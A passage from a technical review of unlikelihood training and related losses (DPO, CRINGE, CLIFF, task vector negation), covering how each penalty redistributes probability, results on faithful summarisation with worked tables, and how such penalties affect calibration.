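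On Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a set of conversations with preferred and rejected replies, DPO produced the widest gap between the two kinds of reply but made perplexity much worse. Unlikelihood training behaved much like ordinary likelihood training.

These results are weak evidence about which loss produces better text. The paper measures the gap as a difference between the probabilities of whole replies, and on CausalDialogue those differences were below 10⁻²⁶. GPT-4 judged replies from some of the models, but not from the one trained with unlikelihood.

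### Where the removed probability goes

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall while both become less probable. *MaPPO* (2025) recounts that several groups found this often happens during training.

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offer a way to analyse such effects. They ask how one update on a prompt $x$ changes the model's log-probabilities for another prompt $x'$. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives their answer for a single next token as

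$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x')\approx-\eta\;\mathcal A(x')\,\mathcal K(x',x)\,\mathcal G(x),$$

where η is the learning rate. $\mathcal G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits for $x$. $\mathcal K$ measures how far the shared weights carry a change in those logits over to the logits for $x'$, and $\mathcal A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. The loss enters only through $\mathcal G$. Replacing gradient ascent with unlikelihood on a single token multiplies $\mathcal G$ by the odds and leaves $\mathcal A$ and $\mathcal K$ as they were.

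Part of the trouble comes from $\mathcal G$. Suppose the unwanted word "fell" is already rare. The table starts from invented probabilities and shows the effect of moving each logit once by its full push.

| Next token | Before | After gradient ascent | After unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.700 | 0.803 | 0.701 |
| climbed | 0.200 | 0.139 | 0.199 |
| grew | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.090 |
| fell (penalised) | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

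Gradient ascent raised the probability of "rose" by 0.10, but at most 0.01 of that could have come from "fell". The rest came from "climbed" and "grew", two harmless alternatives. Gradient ascent raises every other logit in proportion to that token's probability, so the most likely token's logit rises most, and the softmax then lowers the probability of the other tokens. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, and use it to explain why running DPO for too long makes even the desired outputs less likely. Once the preferred and rejected answers diverge, their contexts differ and the effects of the two halves of DPO don't cancel exactly, so the rejected half acts much like plain gradient ascent on text that may already be improbable.

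Unlikelihood takes little probability from "climbed" and "grew" here because its updates are small. If training consisted only of small penalty steps on "fell", unlikelihood and gradient ascent would take the model along the same path, with unlikelihood moving more slowly. Lowering "fell" to 0.002 would reduce the probabilities of "climbed" and "grew" by about as much with either loss. In practice, likelihood updates compete with the penalty, and they outweigh the unlikelihood penalty once the unwanted token is rare because that penalty fades.

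*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, likewise attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers on which the loss is already small. DPO's weight does not reduce their gradient enough. With β = 0.1, the weight falls only from 0.50β to 0.39β after the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's has grown 100-fold. The factor *p* in the unlikelihood push would reduce the gradient much more in such cases.

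The shared weights, represented by $\mathcal K$, cause a separate problem. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. The logit pushes alone can't explain this, because in a one-word comparison DPO pushes the logit of "No" up and that of "Never" down by equal amounts, and doesn't push the logit of "Yes" at all.

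This happens because a model computes each word's logit by multiplying a vector for the context by a vector for the word, and words with related meanings tend to have related vectors. Suppose each vector is a single number, and a word's number measures how negative it is, with "Yes" at −2, "No" at 2 and "Never" at 3. To favour "No" over "Never", training can lower the context's number. Lowering it by 1 changes the logits by +2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never". "No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains on both.

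This can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They found that the damage came mainly from pairs in which the model represents the two answers similarly. Removing those pairs worked better than adding a likelihood term for the preferred answer.

The "No" and "Never" example applies to unlikelihood training as well as DPO. An unlikelihood penalty on "Never" would also lower the context's number, making "No" less probable too. The likelihood term counteracts this, but not always enough. In Li and colleagues' experiment on contradictory sentence pairs, acceptable replies still became less probable.

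Some newer methods are designed to limit these effects within DPO. *MaPPO* reduces the downward pressure on the rejected answer. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to errors that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves sharply. To counter it, the method perturbs the output layer's weights during training.

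### Does the one-step account hold over a whole run?

The calculations above describe single updates, whereas Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined full training runs in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*. They took the answers a model gave at the end of training and calculated, at earlier checkpoints, whether the next update would make those answers more probable and how much the positive and negative parts of the loss each contributed.

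NPO, which has only a negative part, moved the model towards its final answers at every checkpoint. This partly follows from the method, since nothing else in the loss could have moved the model there, but it does show that the direction was steady. In DPO, on prompts like those in the training data, the preferred answers accounted for most of the movement towards the final answers, and the negative part had no clear effect in that direction. On related prompts from another dataset, the negative part first moved the model away from the final answers and later towards them. In two reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, the negative part mostly offset the positive part.

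So a one-step calculation of where probability goes does not reliably predict the result of a long training run that also rewards good text. The same is presumably true of unlikelihood training, which is nearly always combined with likelihood training, but Wang and colleagues did not test it.

### CRINGE

The CRINGE loss chooses a recipient for the removed probability without needing a pair, by drawing an alternative to each bad token from the model's own top predictions. It minimises

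$$\log\left(1+e^{\,a_{\text{neg}}-a_{\text{alt}}}\right),$$

where $a_{\text{neg}}$ and $a_{\text{alt}}$ are the logits of the bad token and the alternative. This pushes the bad token down and the alternative up by $p_{\text{neg}}/(p_{\text{neg}}+p_{\text{alt}})$, and exerts no push on any other logit.

If the bad token has a probability of 0.01 and the alternative 0.70, CRINGE pushes the bad token down by 0.014, close to unlikelihood's 0.01. The losses differ when the model is unsure. A model guessing someone's birthday might spread its probability over a hundred dates at 0.01 each. Unlikelihood would push a wrong date down by only 0.01, while CRINGE would push it down by 0.5 and push another date up by the same amount. That other date is almost certainly wrong too. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a model good enough to suggest reasonable alternatives.

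In a third test, on open-ended conversation, CRINGE and unlikelihood scored closer to each other than they had on toxic replies and contradictions. Adolphs and colleagues fine-tuned a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters on about 22,000 conversations in which people had marked each of its replies as good or bad, then measured word overlap with human replies (F1, here out of 100). The original chatbot scored 14.9, unlikelihood 17.5, and CRINGE 17.8 with or without further rounds of training on its own replies. On topics absent from the training data, unlikelihood scored 18.5 and CRINGE 18.4, but CRINGE fell to 17.8 with the further rounds. Adolphs and colleagues think overfitting may have caused the drop.

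## Penalising unfaithful summaries: the effect on factuality

The clearest tests of whether unlikelihood training reduces factual errors use summaries, because a reader can check each statement in a summary against its source. Suppose an article reports that profits rose in Europe and costs rose in Asia. "Profits rose in Asia" is an intrinsic error, because it combines details from the article wrongly. "Profits rose in Brazil" is an extrinsic error, because the article doesn't mention Brazil.

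### CLIFF: two losses on the same wrong summaries

In *CLIFF*, Cao and Wang (2021) used unlikelihood training as a baseline for their own loss. They fine-tuned the summarisation models BART and PEGASUS on news articles from XSum and CNN/DailyMail. Both models are far weaker than current ones, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. But Cao and Wang used the same wrong summaries for both losses, so the comparison is useful.

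The wrong summaries came from four procedures. One of the reference summaries described an owl "found emaciated in Flintshire", and it shows how they differ:

- Entity swap replaces a name with another of the same type from the article, so "Flintshire" becomes "Bettisfield".
- Mask-and-fill blanks out the name and has BART fill the gap without seeing the article, which gave "a field in South Yorkshire".
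- Regeneration gives a summarisation model the article and the start of the reference, up to "emaciated in", and lets it write the rest. It wrote "Nottinghamshire".
- Low-confidence output uses a whole summary written by the model, if the model gave a low probability to the first token of a name or number.

Other versions of mask-and-fill and regeneration altered a relation between two phrases instead of a single name. Cao and Wang added a seventh set of wrong summaries, made by the procedure that produced the training data for FactCC, an automatic fact-checker.

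The unlikelihood baseline penalised every token of a wrong summary, with the same weight as the likelihood loss. CLIFF's contrastive loss instead acts on a vector $h$ that represents a whole summary, computed from the model's internal activations. For two correct summaries $i$ and $j$ of the same article, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(h_i,h_j)}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{\text{sim}(h_i,h_k)}},$$

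where sim is cosine similarity and the sum covers all the other summaries of the article, correct and wrong. The second correct summary is the reference translated into German and back. If the two correct summaries have a similarity of 0.9, and one wrong summary has a similarity of 0.8 to the first, the loss is 0.64. It falls to 0.34 if training reduces the wrong summary's similarity to zero. The loss therefore teaches the model to represent correct and wrong summaries differently, and it changes token probabilities only indirectly.

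Cao and Wang's main measure was QuestEval, which generates questions from the summary and tries to answer them from the article, then does the reverse. It combines the two results into one score. For BART, likelihood training alone scored 33.09 on XSum and 50.94 on CNN/DailyMail. The other scores were:

| Wrong summaries | XSum, unlikelihood | XSum, CLIFF | CNN/DailyMail, unlikelihood | CNN/DailyMail, CLIFF |
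|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | 32.90 | 33.30 | 49.77 | 51.05 |
| Mask-and-fill, names | 33.21 | 33.32 | 51.01 | 50.98 |
| Mask-and-fill, relations | 33.18 | 33.35 | 51.00 | 51.03 |
| Regeneration, names | 32.41 | 33.15 | 50.97 | 51.04 |
| Regeneration, relations | 30.86 | 33.22 | 50.97 | 50.96 |
| Low-confidence output | 32.01 | 33.35 | 50.82 | 51.05 |
| FactCC procedure | 32.93 | 33.15 | 50.60 | 51.02 |

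CLIFF scored higher than unlikelihood training in 12 of these 14 comparisons and in 11 of the 14 with PEGASUS. Half of the 28 gaps are below 0.2 points, and only four exceed one point. The significance tests compare CLIFF with likelihood training, not with unlikelihood training. The two methods differ more clearly in reliability. CLIFF beat likelihood training in all 28 cases, while unlikelihood training did so in 19.

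Low-confidence summaries were among the best negative examples for CLIFF on XSum and among the worst for unlikelihood training. With BART, penalising them also cut ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the reference, from 37.14 to 32.04. This is probably because the unlikelihood gradient is larger for tokens to which the model gives a higher probability. In one BART summary, the model gave a probability of 0.10 to the start of "Manchester City", which was wrong, and 0.92 to "Wayne", which was correct. A penalty on the whole summary would push down the logit of "Wayne" about nine times as hard as that of the incorrect token. Cao and Wang found that low confidence was typical of extrinsic errors in names and numbers, so unlikelihood is weakest on many of the tokens that most need to be suppressed.

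### What human judges saw

Three judges compared each method's summaries of 100 articles from each dataset with those of the likelihood-trained BART. The table shows how often they found the method's summary more or less factual; the rest were ties.

| Method | XSum, more factual | XSum, less factual | CNN/DailyMail, more factual | CNN/DailyMail, less factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood, mask-and-fill | 26.3% | 11.7% | 17.3% | 3.0% |
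| CLIFF, low-confidence output | 31.3% | 7.0% | 20.0% | 2.3% |
| CLIFF, summaries of other articles | 21.7% | 10.3% | 20.7% | 2.3% |
| Reranking with FactCC | 23.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 0.7% |

Unlikelihood training made summaries more factual on both datasets, and CLIFF trained on low-confidence output did somewhat better on XSum. The difference may not come from the loss alone, because the two models trained on different wrong summaries. The unlikelihood model used summaries made by masking names and filling in the blanks, which wasn't an unfair choice because this method gave unlikelihood its best QuestEval scores with BART. The judges also found that CLIFF more often replaced an error with the correct detail.

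Reranking picks the beam search candidate that FactCC rates highest, with no extra training of the summariser. On XSum, it scored slightly lower than likelihood training on QuestEval (32.95 against 33.09), but the judges found its summaries more factual five times as often as less factual. QuestEval differences of 0.1 or 0.2 are therefore poor evidence that one method is more faithful than another. In Cao and Wang's annotations, the correlation between QuestEval and the share of erroneous tokens was −0.43 on XSum and −0.33 on CNN/DailyMail.

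Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, used a similar contrastive loss on long summaries of hospital records and of chemistry and biomedical papers. They built 66 candidate summaries per document and tried different ways of choosing two correct and two wrong ones. Faithfulness improved most when the wrong summaries copied heavily from the source and the model was fairly likely to write them. Unlikelihood training also penalises probable text most, but their faithfulness experiments used only the contrastive loss.

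### Marking the unfaithful words

Artificial errors may differ from the errors a model makes, and penalising a whole summary also penalises its correct words. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tried to solve both problems in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*. They had four models summarise news from CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and chat conversations from SAMSum. The models were Llama 3.2 1B, SmolLM2 1.7B, OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, where the last number is the approximate size in billions of parameters.

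OpenAI's GPT-4o then compared each summary with its source and listed the unfaithful spans. Summaries with no listed spans became good examples, and the rest became bad ones. This produced 111,897 training examples, 64,219 good and 47,678 bad. The smallest model made far more errors. On SAMSum, GPT-4o found unfaithful text in 83% of that model's summaries, compared with 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's.

For unlikelihood training, Huang and colleagues combined the likelihood loss on good summaries, weighted by 1 − ε, with the penalty on the marked tokens of bad ones, weighted by ε. The ratio of the two weights, ε/(1 − ε), is equivalent to α, so ε = 0.5 corresponds to α = 1. Gradient ascent used the same weights and marked tokens, and neither method trained on the unmarked tokens of bad summaries.

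Span labels limit the penalty to part of a summary, but they don't always isolate the error. The instructions to GPT-4o include a sample summary containing the clause "the entire wreckage will be recovered within a day", although the article says the work is expected to take several days. The sample answer marks the whole clause, so "the", "will" and "be" would be penalised too. In the smallest model's unfaithful summaries of SAMSum conversations, marked spans covered 42.6% of the tokens on average.

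The baseline was trained with likelihood on the good summaries alone. This is a better control than the one in Li and colleagues' work on contradictions, because the unlikelihood model also learns from the good summaries and differs from the baseline only in the penalty. All the models were trained with LoRA for one pass through the data.

### Task vector negation

The third method subtracts the effect of training on bad text from a model's weights. A task vector is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before it, $\tau=\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_{\text{pre}}$. If a weight is 1.0 before a model trains on toxic text and 1.3 afterwards, its entry in the vector is 0.3, and subtracting that from the original weight gives 0.7. Negation does this for every weight, in the hope of making the original model less toxic.

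*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced this technique. On GPT-2 Large it reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed within 0.5 points of the original. Gradient ascent also made the model less toxic, but it raised perplexity unacceptably.

Choubey, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *CaPE*, had already used a similar subtraction to reduce hallucination. They fine-tuned one copy of a summarisation model on the cleanest part of its training data and another on the noisiest. They then subtracted the noisy copy's weights from the clean copy's and added a multiple of the difference to the original model's weights. On XSum, the share of summaries in which an automatic checker found no error rose from 34.75% to 40.55%, while overlap with the reference summaries almost stayed the same. A larger multiple raised the share to 48.78%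 but reduced the overlap. However, the same checker had helped to select the training data, and scores from two other checkers rose by only about 2% and 5%.

Huang and colleagues combined two task vectors, one from faithful summaries and one from unfaithful ones:

$$\theta=\theta_{\text{pre}}+(1-\varepsilon)\,\tau_{\text{pos}}-\varepsilon\,\tau_{\text{neg}}.$$

They do not specify whether the training behind $\tau_{\text{neg}}$ covered whole summaries or only the marked spans.

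The two vectors probably have much in common, since both models learn to write summaries. Call the common part $s$, and write $\tau_{\text{pos}}=s+f$ and $\tau_{\text{neg}}=s+h$. The formula then adds

$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,s+(1-\varepsilon)\,f-\varepsilon\,h$$

to the original weights. With ε = 0.3, the new model keeps 40% of the common part. With ε = 0.5 it keeps none, and with ε = 0.7 it subtracts 40%, which could remove some of the model's ability to summarise. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) blames the same kind of overlap for the poor results of plain negation on Llama-2-7B, where it could not reduce toxicity effectively without harming performance on reasoning and general knowledge. The algebra is only a rough guide, because a network's behaviour does not change in proportion to its weights. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) makes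 this point about task vectors in general.

### Which method worked best?

Huang and colleagues scored the summaries mainly with G-Eval, which prompts GPT-4o to reason step by step and then rate, out of 5, how consistent a summary is with its source. They used ε = 0.01 for gradient ascent, 0.5 for unlikelihood and 0.3 for task vector negation.

| Dataset | Model | Baseline | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | Task vector negation |
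|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | Llama 3.2 1B | 4.035 | 4.094 | 4.166 | 4.010 |
| SAMSum | SmolLM2 1.7B | 4.170 | 4.176 | 4.342 | 4.231 |
| SAMSum | OLMo 2 7B | 4.528 | 4.546 | 4.675 | 4.733 |
| SAMSum | Llama 3.1 8B | 4.581 | 4.641 | 4.749 | 4.760 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Llama 3.2 1B | 4.139 | 4.171 | 4.306 | 4.084 |
| CNN/DailyMail | SmolLM2 1.7B | 4.292 | 4.309 | 4.455 | 4.443 |
| CNN/DailyMail | OLMo 2 7B | 4.641 | 4.693 | 4.767 | 4.709 |
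| CNN/DailyMail | Llama 3.1 8B | 4.733 | 4.737 | 4.796 | 4.785 |
| XSum | Llama 3.2 1B | 3.875 | 3.838 | 4.100 | 3.741 |
| XSum | SmolLM2 1.7B | 3.993 | 4.031 | 4.237 | 4.089 |
| XSum | OLMo 2 7B | 4.379 | 4.424 | 4.601 | 4.545 |
| XSum | Llama 3.1 8B | 4.585 | 4.632 | 4.702 | 4.686 |

According to the abstract, unlikelihood is the most effective of the three methods. The SAMSum results, which the paper presents first, don't fully support this, because task vector negation scored higher on the two larger models. The claim is better supported across all three datasets, with unlikelihood scoring highest in 10 of the 12 rows. Its average gain over the baseline was 0.16 points, compared with 0.07 for task vector negation and 0.03 for gradient ascent.

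Most of unlikelihood training's lead over task vector negation comes from the small models. On the 7B and 8B models, the average gains were almost the same, at 0.14 for unlikelihood and 0.13 for negation. On the 1B and 1.7B models, unlikelihood gained 0.18 and negation 0.02. Negation lowered the score of Llama 3.2 1B on all three datasets, so the paper's statement that every method helped regardless of the model is too strong.

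Unlikelihood training brings consistent but modest gains. On SAMSum, the penalty raised Llama 3.2 1B's score by 0.13 points, about a quarter of the 0.55-point gap between its baseline and that of Llama 3.1 8B.

### How much weight the penalty can bear

Huang and colleagues also varied ε and averaged the G-Eval scores over the three datasets. Unlikelihood improved on the baseline even at ε = 0.7, where the penalty has 2.3 times the weight of the likelihood loss. Gradient ascent helped slightly at ε = 0.01, but as ε rose it made the models worse until they could no longer write coherent text. This fits the difference between the two methods' gradients, since gradient ascent keeps pushing down strongly on tokens that already have low probability. Task vector negation tolerated moderate values of ε, but its scores fell at higher values on every model except SmolLM2.

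This tolerance is a practical advantage, since a poor choice of ε does less harm with unlikelihood. It also makes the main comparison harder to interpret, because if gradient ascent works only in a narrow range around 0.01, a finer search there might have found a better setting. The paper describes a training set and a test set but mentions no separate validation set for choosing ε.

### GPT-4o as annotator and judge

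GPT-4o both marked the errors in the training data and supplied the G-Eval scores. If it tends to mark a harmless phrase as unfaithful, the penalty teaches the models to avoid that phrase, and GPT-4o then gives them higher scores for avoiding it. If it overlooks some kind of error, the training will not penalise that error and the scores will not count it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish how reliable the annotations are, and report no human ratings of the summaries.

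AlignScore, a separate model trained to judge whether one text supports another, also gave unlikelihood a higher score than the baseline in all 12 cases, by 0.025 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be just an effect of GPT-4o's preferences. The ranking of the methods is less certain, since AlignScore put unlikelihood first in seven cases and task vector negation first in the other five, including all three datasets for Llama 3.1 8B.

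Neither metric directly penalises a summary for leaving things out. In one SAMSum conversation, Pam has to shop, cook and clean, so she asks Robert to collect some balloons, and he asks her to text him the shop's address. In the baseline summary, Robert wrongly provides the address. The unlikelihood model's summary corrected this but left out Pam's reason for needing help. The summary from task vector negation contained two errors, that Pam asked for help with the chores and that she gave Robert the address. One example can't establish a trend, but a model that learns to omit details it might get wrong would score well on consistency.

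The results also don't show whether the fine-tuned models are more faithful than the originals, because the comparison starts from models that had already trained on good summaries. Fine-tuning can cause hallucination. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.1 8B on summaries written by clinicians nearly doubled the number of hallucinations, to 57. Huang and colleagues trained on summaries that GPT-4o had checked, which should reduce this risk.

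### BARTScore, and unlikelihood training for a scorer

Huang and colleagues used a third metric, BARTScore, but drew no conclusions from it. Their version is the average log-probability that a BART model assigns to the tokens of the source document, given the summary. On SAMSum, 8 of the 12 fine-tuned models scored below the baseline. They suspect that the penalties caused this, because the penalties lower token probabilities, which BARTScore averages.

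The full results don't fit that explanation well. Unlikelihood training raised BARTScore in 9 of 12 cases, including all four models on CNN/DailyMail, while task vector negation lowered it almost everywhere. The probabilities also come from a separate BART model that the training doesn't change, so the penalty could affect the score only by changing what the summariser writes. BARTScore may partly measure coverage, because a more detailed summary makes more of the source predictable. If so, the rise under unlikelihood training is mildly reassuring evidence that the models did not simply leave more out.

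BARTScore was already known to be weak on SAMSum. In *ED-FAITH*, Huang, Celikyilmaz and Li (2022) compared automatic scores with human ratings of faithfulness for summaries from six models. They used BARTScore in the other direction, computing the probability of the summary given the source. Its rank correlation with the human ratings was only 0.18, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

They then used unlikelihood training to improve the scorer. They wanted BART to give unfaithful summaries a lower probability so that the probability would better measure faithfulness, rather than to improve BART's writing. The negative examples were entity swaps, mask-and-fill summaries and the output of a BART model trained on XSum, which they treated as complete hallucinations. The weight α was 0.1, and each figure is an average of three runs.

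| Training of the scorer | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| News summaries only | 0.184 |
| Likelihood training on SAMSum | 0.328 |
| With penalty on entity swaps | 0.341 |
| With penalty on mask-and-fill summaries | 0.340 |
| With penalty on hallucinated summaries | 0.330 |
| With penalty on swaps and mask-and-fill | 0.335 |
| With penalty on all three | 0.344 |

Likelihood training on the right kind of conversations accounts for about 90% of the improvement, and the penalty added at most 0.017. Combining swaps with mask-and-fill worked slightly less well than using either alone, which suggests that some of these differences are noise. T0, a larger model with 11 billion parameters, reached 0.378 as a scorer without the penalty.

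The experiment still gives evidence about how unlikelihood changes probabilities. The penalised scorer's rankings of summaries it had not trained on were slightly closer to human rankings, so the effect extended beyond the wrong summaries in the training data. But even the best scorer's results agreed only loosely with human ratings, and small differences in any of these metrics call for caution.

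### Preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues did not compare their methods with DPO, and they list this as a limitation. They also left out contrastive learning, because a token-level version would need a correct token to pair with each wrong one. They could probably have built many of the pairs that DPO needs, since four models summarised the same collections of articles.

The study of clinical summaries used a hallucination detector to guide preference optimisation. This cut the number of hallucinations to 15, which was 74% fewer than after ordinary fine-tuning and about 48% fewer than the original model produced. *TrueBrief* (2026) also uses DPO to train small models to summarise faithfully, and examines how the results depend on model size and data quality. The clinical study's main comparison doesn't include an unlikelihood model, and its hallucination counts can't be compared with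 G-Eval scores, so it's still unclear which loss works better on summaries.

### Factual questions and images

Good results on summaries don't imply good results on factual questions, because a summariser is given an article that contains the right answer. If the penalty lowers the probability of "Asia", the model can still get "Europe" from the article. A model answering from memory may have no such source, as when it has to guess a birthday.

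Little direct evidence exists on how penalising unfaithful summaries affects factuality. *Understanding by Understanding Not*, which penalised words that contradicted a preceding sentence, also tried the penalty without that sentence. The resulting BERT model did poorly on LAMA, a fill-in-the-blank test of factual knowledge, and on a version of it with negated statements. According to the paper, this was expected, because a word that doesn't fit one arbitrary sentence isn't necessarily false.

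*Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) proposes that future work use unlikelihood training against false statements to which a model gives high probability, such as those that confuse two closely related people or places. The paper does not test this idea.

*Do I Really Know?* (2026) masks hallucinated answers during training instead of penalising them. It trains a model to answer a question, check the answer with a second question, and then decide whether to answer or abstain. Some training examples contain a hallucinated first answer, and the loss skips those words but still includes the checks that follow. Hallucination rates fell by between 9.7% and 53.3% across several models, and recall fell by between 0.4% and 5.7%. The published summary of results does not compare masking with a penalty on the hallucinated answers, though one would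 have been easy to add.

*R2D2* (2022) used the unlikelihood loss when generating text from structured data, to penalise tokens that the data did not support. *Unlikelihood Tuning on Negative Samples Amazingly Improves Zero-Shot Translation* (2023) mentions a system for conversations about images that used unlikelihood training to make wrong answers less probable, and credits it with state-of-the-art results for its time. More recent work on image description has favoured other losses. For example, the REVERSE method, introduced in *Generate, but Verify* (2025), masks hallucinated phrases instead of penalising them.

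Image researchers often measure how much of a picture a description covers as well as how often it is wrong, because improving one can worsen the other. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) compared REVERSE with its own DPO method on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that describes images. REVERSE had the lower hallucination rate, 10.2 against 14.7, but coverage fell from 51.7 in the original model to 26.9 with REVERSE, compared with a drop of 5.1 points with the DPO method. Unlikelihood training on summaries needs the same check, because a penalty on unfaithful spans can reduce errors by teaching the model to leave out a detail instead of correcting it.

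## What the penalty does to a model's probabilities

A model's probabilities determine what it writes, and researchers also use them to estimate its confidence. A penalty that lowers some of these probabilities therefore affects calibration, even if the developer only wanted fewer repeats or errors. It can make calibration better or worse, depending on which tokens become negative candidates and which other loss terms apply at those positions.

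### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if, at every confidence level *p*, a share *p* of its predictions is correct. Few test sets contain enough answers at exactly the same confidence, so researchers group answers with similar confidence into bins, usually ten of equal width. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

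$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Forty answers have an average confidence of 0.95, and 32 of them (80%) are right. The other 60 have an average confidence of 0.65, and 42 of them (70%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.09.

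*Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines* (2020) points out that the result depends on the number of bins and where they begin and end. If all 100 answers shared one bin, the average confidence would be 0.77 and the accuracy 0.74. The ECE would be only 0.03, because overconfidence in one group would partly cancel underconfidence in the other.

### Calibration and ranking

A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures this separation as the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.7 has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, make the same point about weather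 forecasts based on historical averages, which are calibrated by construction but often too vague to be useful.

A model can also rank every right answer above every wrong one and still be badly calibrated. If it assigns a probability of 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one, its AUROC is 1. But if half of its answers are wrong, its ECE is about 0.49.

Training can change a model's calibration error (ECE) much more than how well its confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC). Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don’t Know*, fine-tuned six models to judge whether answers were correct. Adding a term that kept each model's predictions close to those of the original cut the average ECE from 29.9% to 10.8%, but AUROC rose only from 70.2% to 71.6%.

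### Confidence in a token or in an answer

In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. Confidence is harder to measure for longer answers because the same answer can be worded in many ways. *Calibration-Tuning* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.2% to a sentence diagnosing a stroke. The model could still be confident in the diagnosis, since many other sentences express it too.

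One solution is to sample many answers and group them by meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, draw 50 answers to each question and take the largest group's share as the confidence. If 35 of the 50 mean Paris, whether they are worded "Paris" or "It's Paris", the confidence is 0.7.

Another solution is to ask the model how likely an answer is to be correct, but its estimate depends on whose answer it appears to be. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, presented the same answers as either the model's own or the user's. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answers appeared as the model's own, depending on the method of asking. An unlikelihood penalty acts on the tokens of an answer, so it affects these estimates only indirectly.

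### Proper scoring rules

A loss is a proper scoring rule if reporting the true probabilities minimises its expected value. It is strictly proper if no other report does equally well. The likelihood loss is strictly proper. If an event happens 70% of the time and a model gives it probability $p$, the expected loss is

$$-0.7\log p-0.3\log(1-p).$$

This is 0.69 at *p* = 0.5, 0.61 at *p* = 0.7 and 0.76 at *p* = 0.9, and it is lowest at exactly *p* = 0.7. The absolute error, which is 1 − *p* when the event happens and *p* when it doesn't, rewards overconfidence, because its expected value, 0.7(1 − *p*) + 0.3*p*, is lowest at *p* = 1.

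Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that if a model matches the true distribution of the next token in every context, the product of its token probabilities gives the true probability of each text. They also explain that the likelihood loss is essentially the only proper scoring rule that depends solely on the probability of the observed outcome. The unlikelihood loss also depends on the probabilities of the negative candidates. This alone doesn't make it improper, since the Brier score uses squared errors over the whole distribution and is strictly proper. One has to check, for each choice of candidates, whether unlikelihood training rewards true probabilities.

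### Penalising a repeat that is sometimes correct

The following calculations use only the definitions of the losses. In Welleck and colleagues' token-level method, an earlier word is a candidate for the penalty whenever it is not the correct next word. In this example, "rose" has already appeared in the context and is the next word with true frequency $q$. The model gives it probability $p$, and it is the only candidate.

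When "rose" comes next, the loss is −log *p*. When another token $i$ comes next, the loss is $-\log p_i-\alpha\log(1-p)$. Writing $p_i=(1-p)\,r_i$, where $r_i$ is the token's share of the remaining probability, gives the expected loss

$$-q\log p-(1+\alpha)(1-q)\log(1-p)-\sum_i q_i\log r_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the true frequency of token $i$. The last term doesn't involve $p$, and it is lowest when the other tokens have the correct proportions relative to one another. Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives

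$$p=\frac{q}{q+(1+\alpha)(1-q)}.$$

The best possible model under this loss therefore divides the true odds of a repeat by 1 + α:

| True frequency of the repeat | Optimum, α = 0 | Optimum, α = 0.5 | Optimum, α = 1 | Optimum, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

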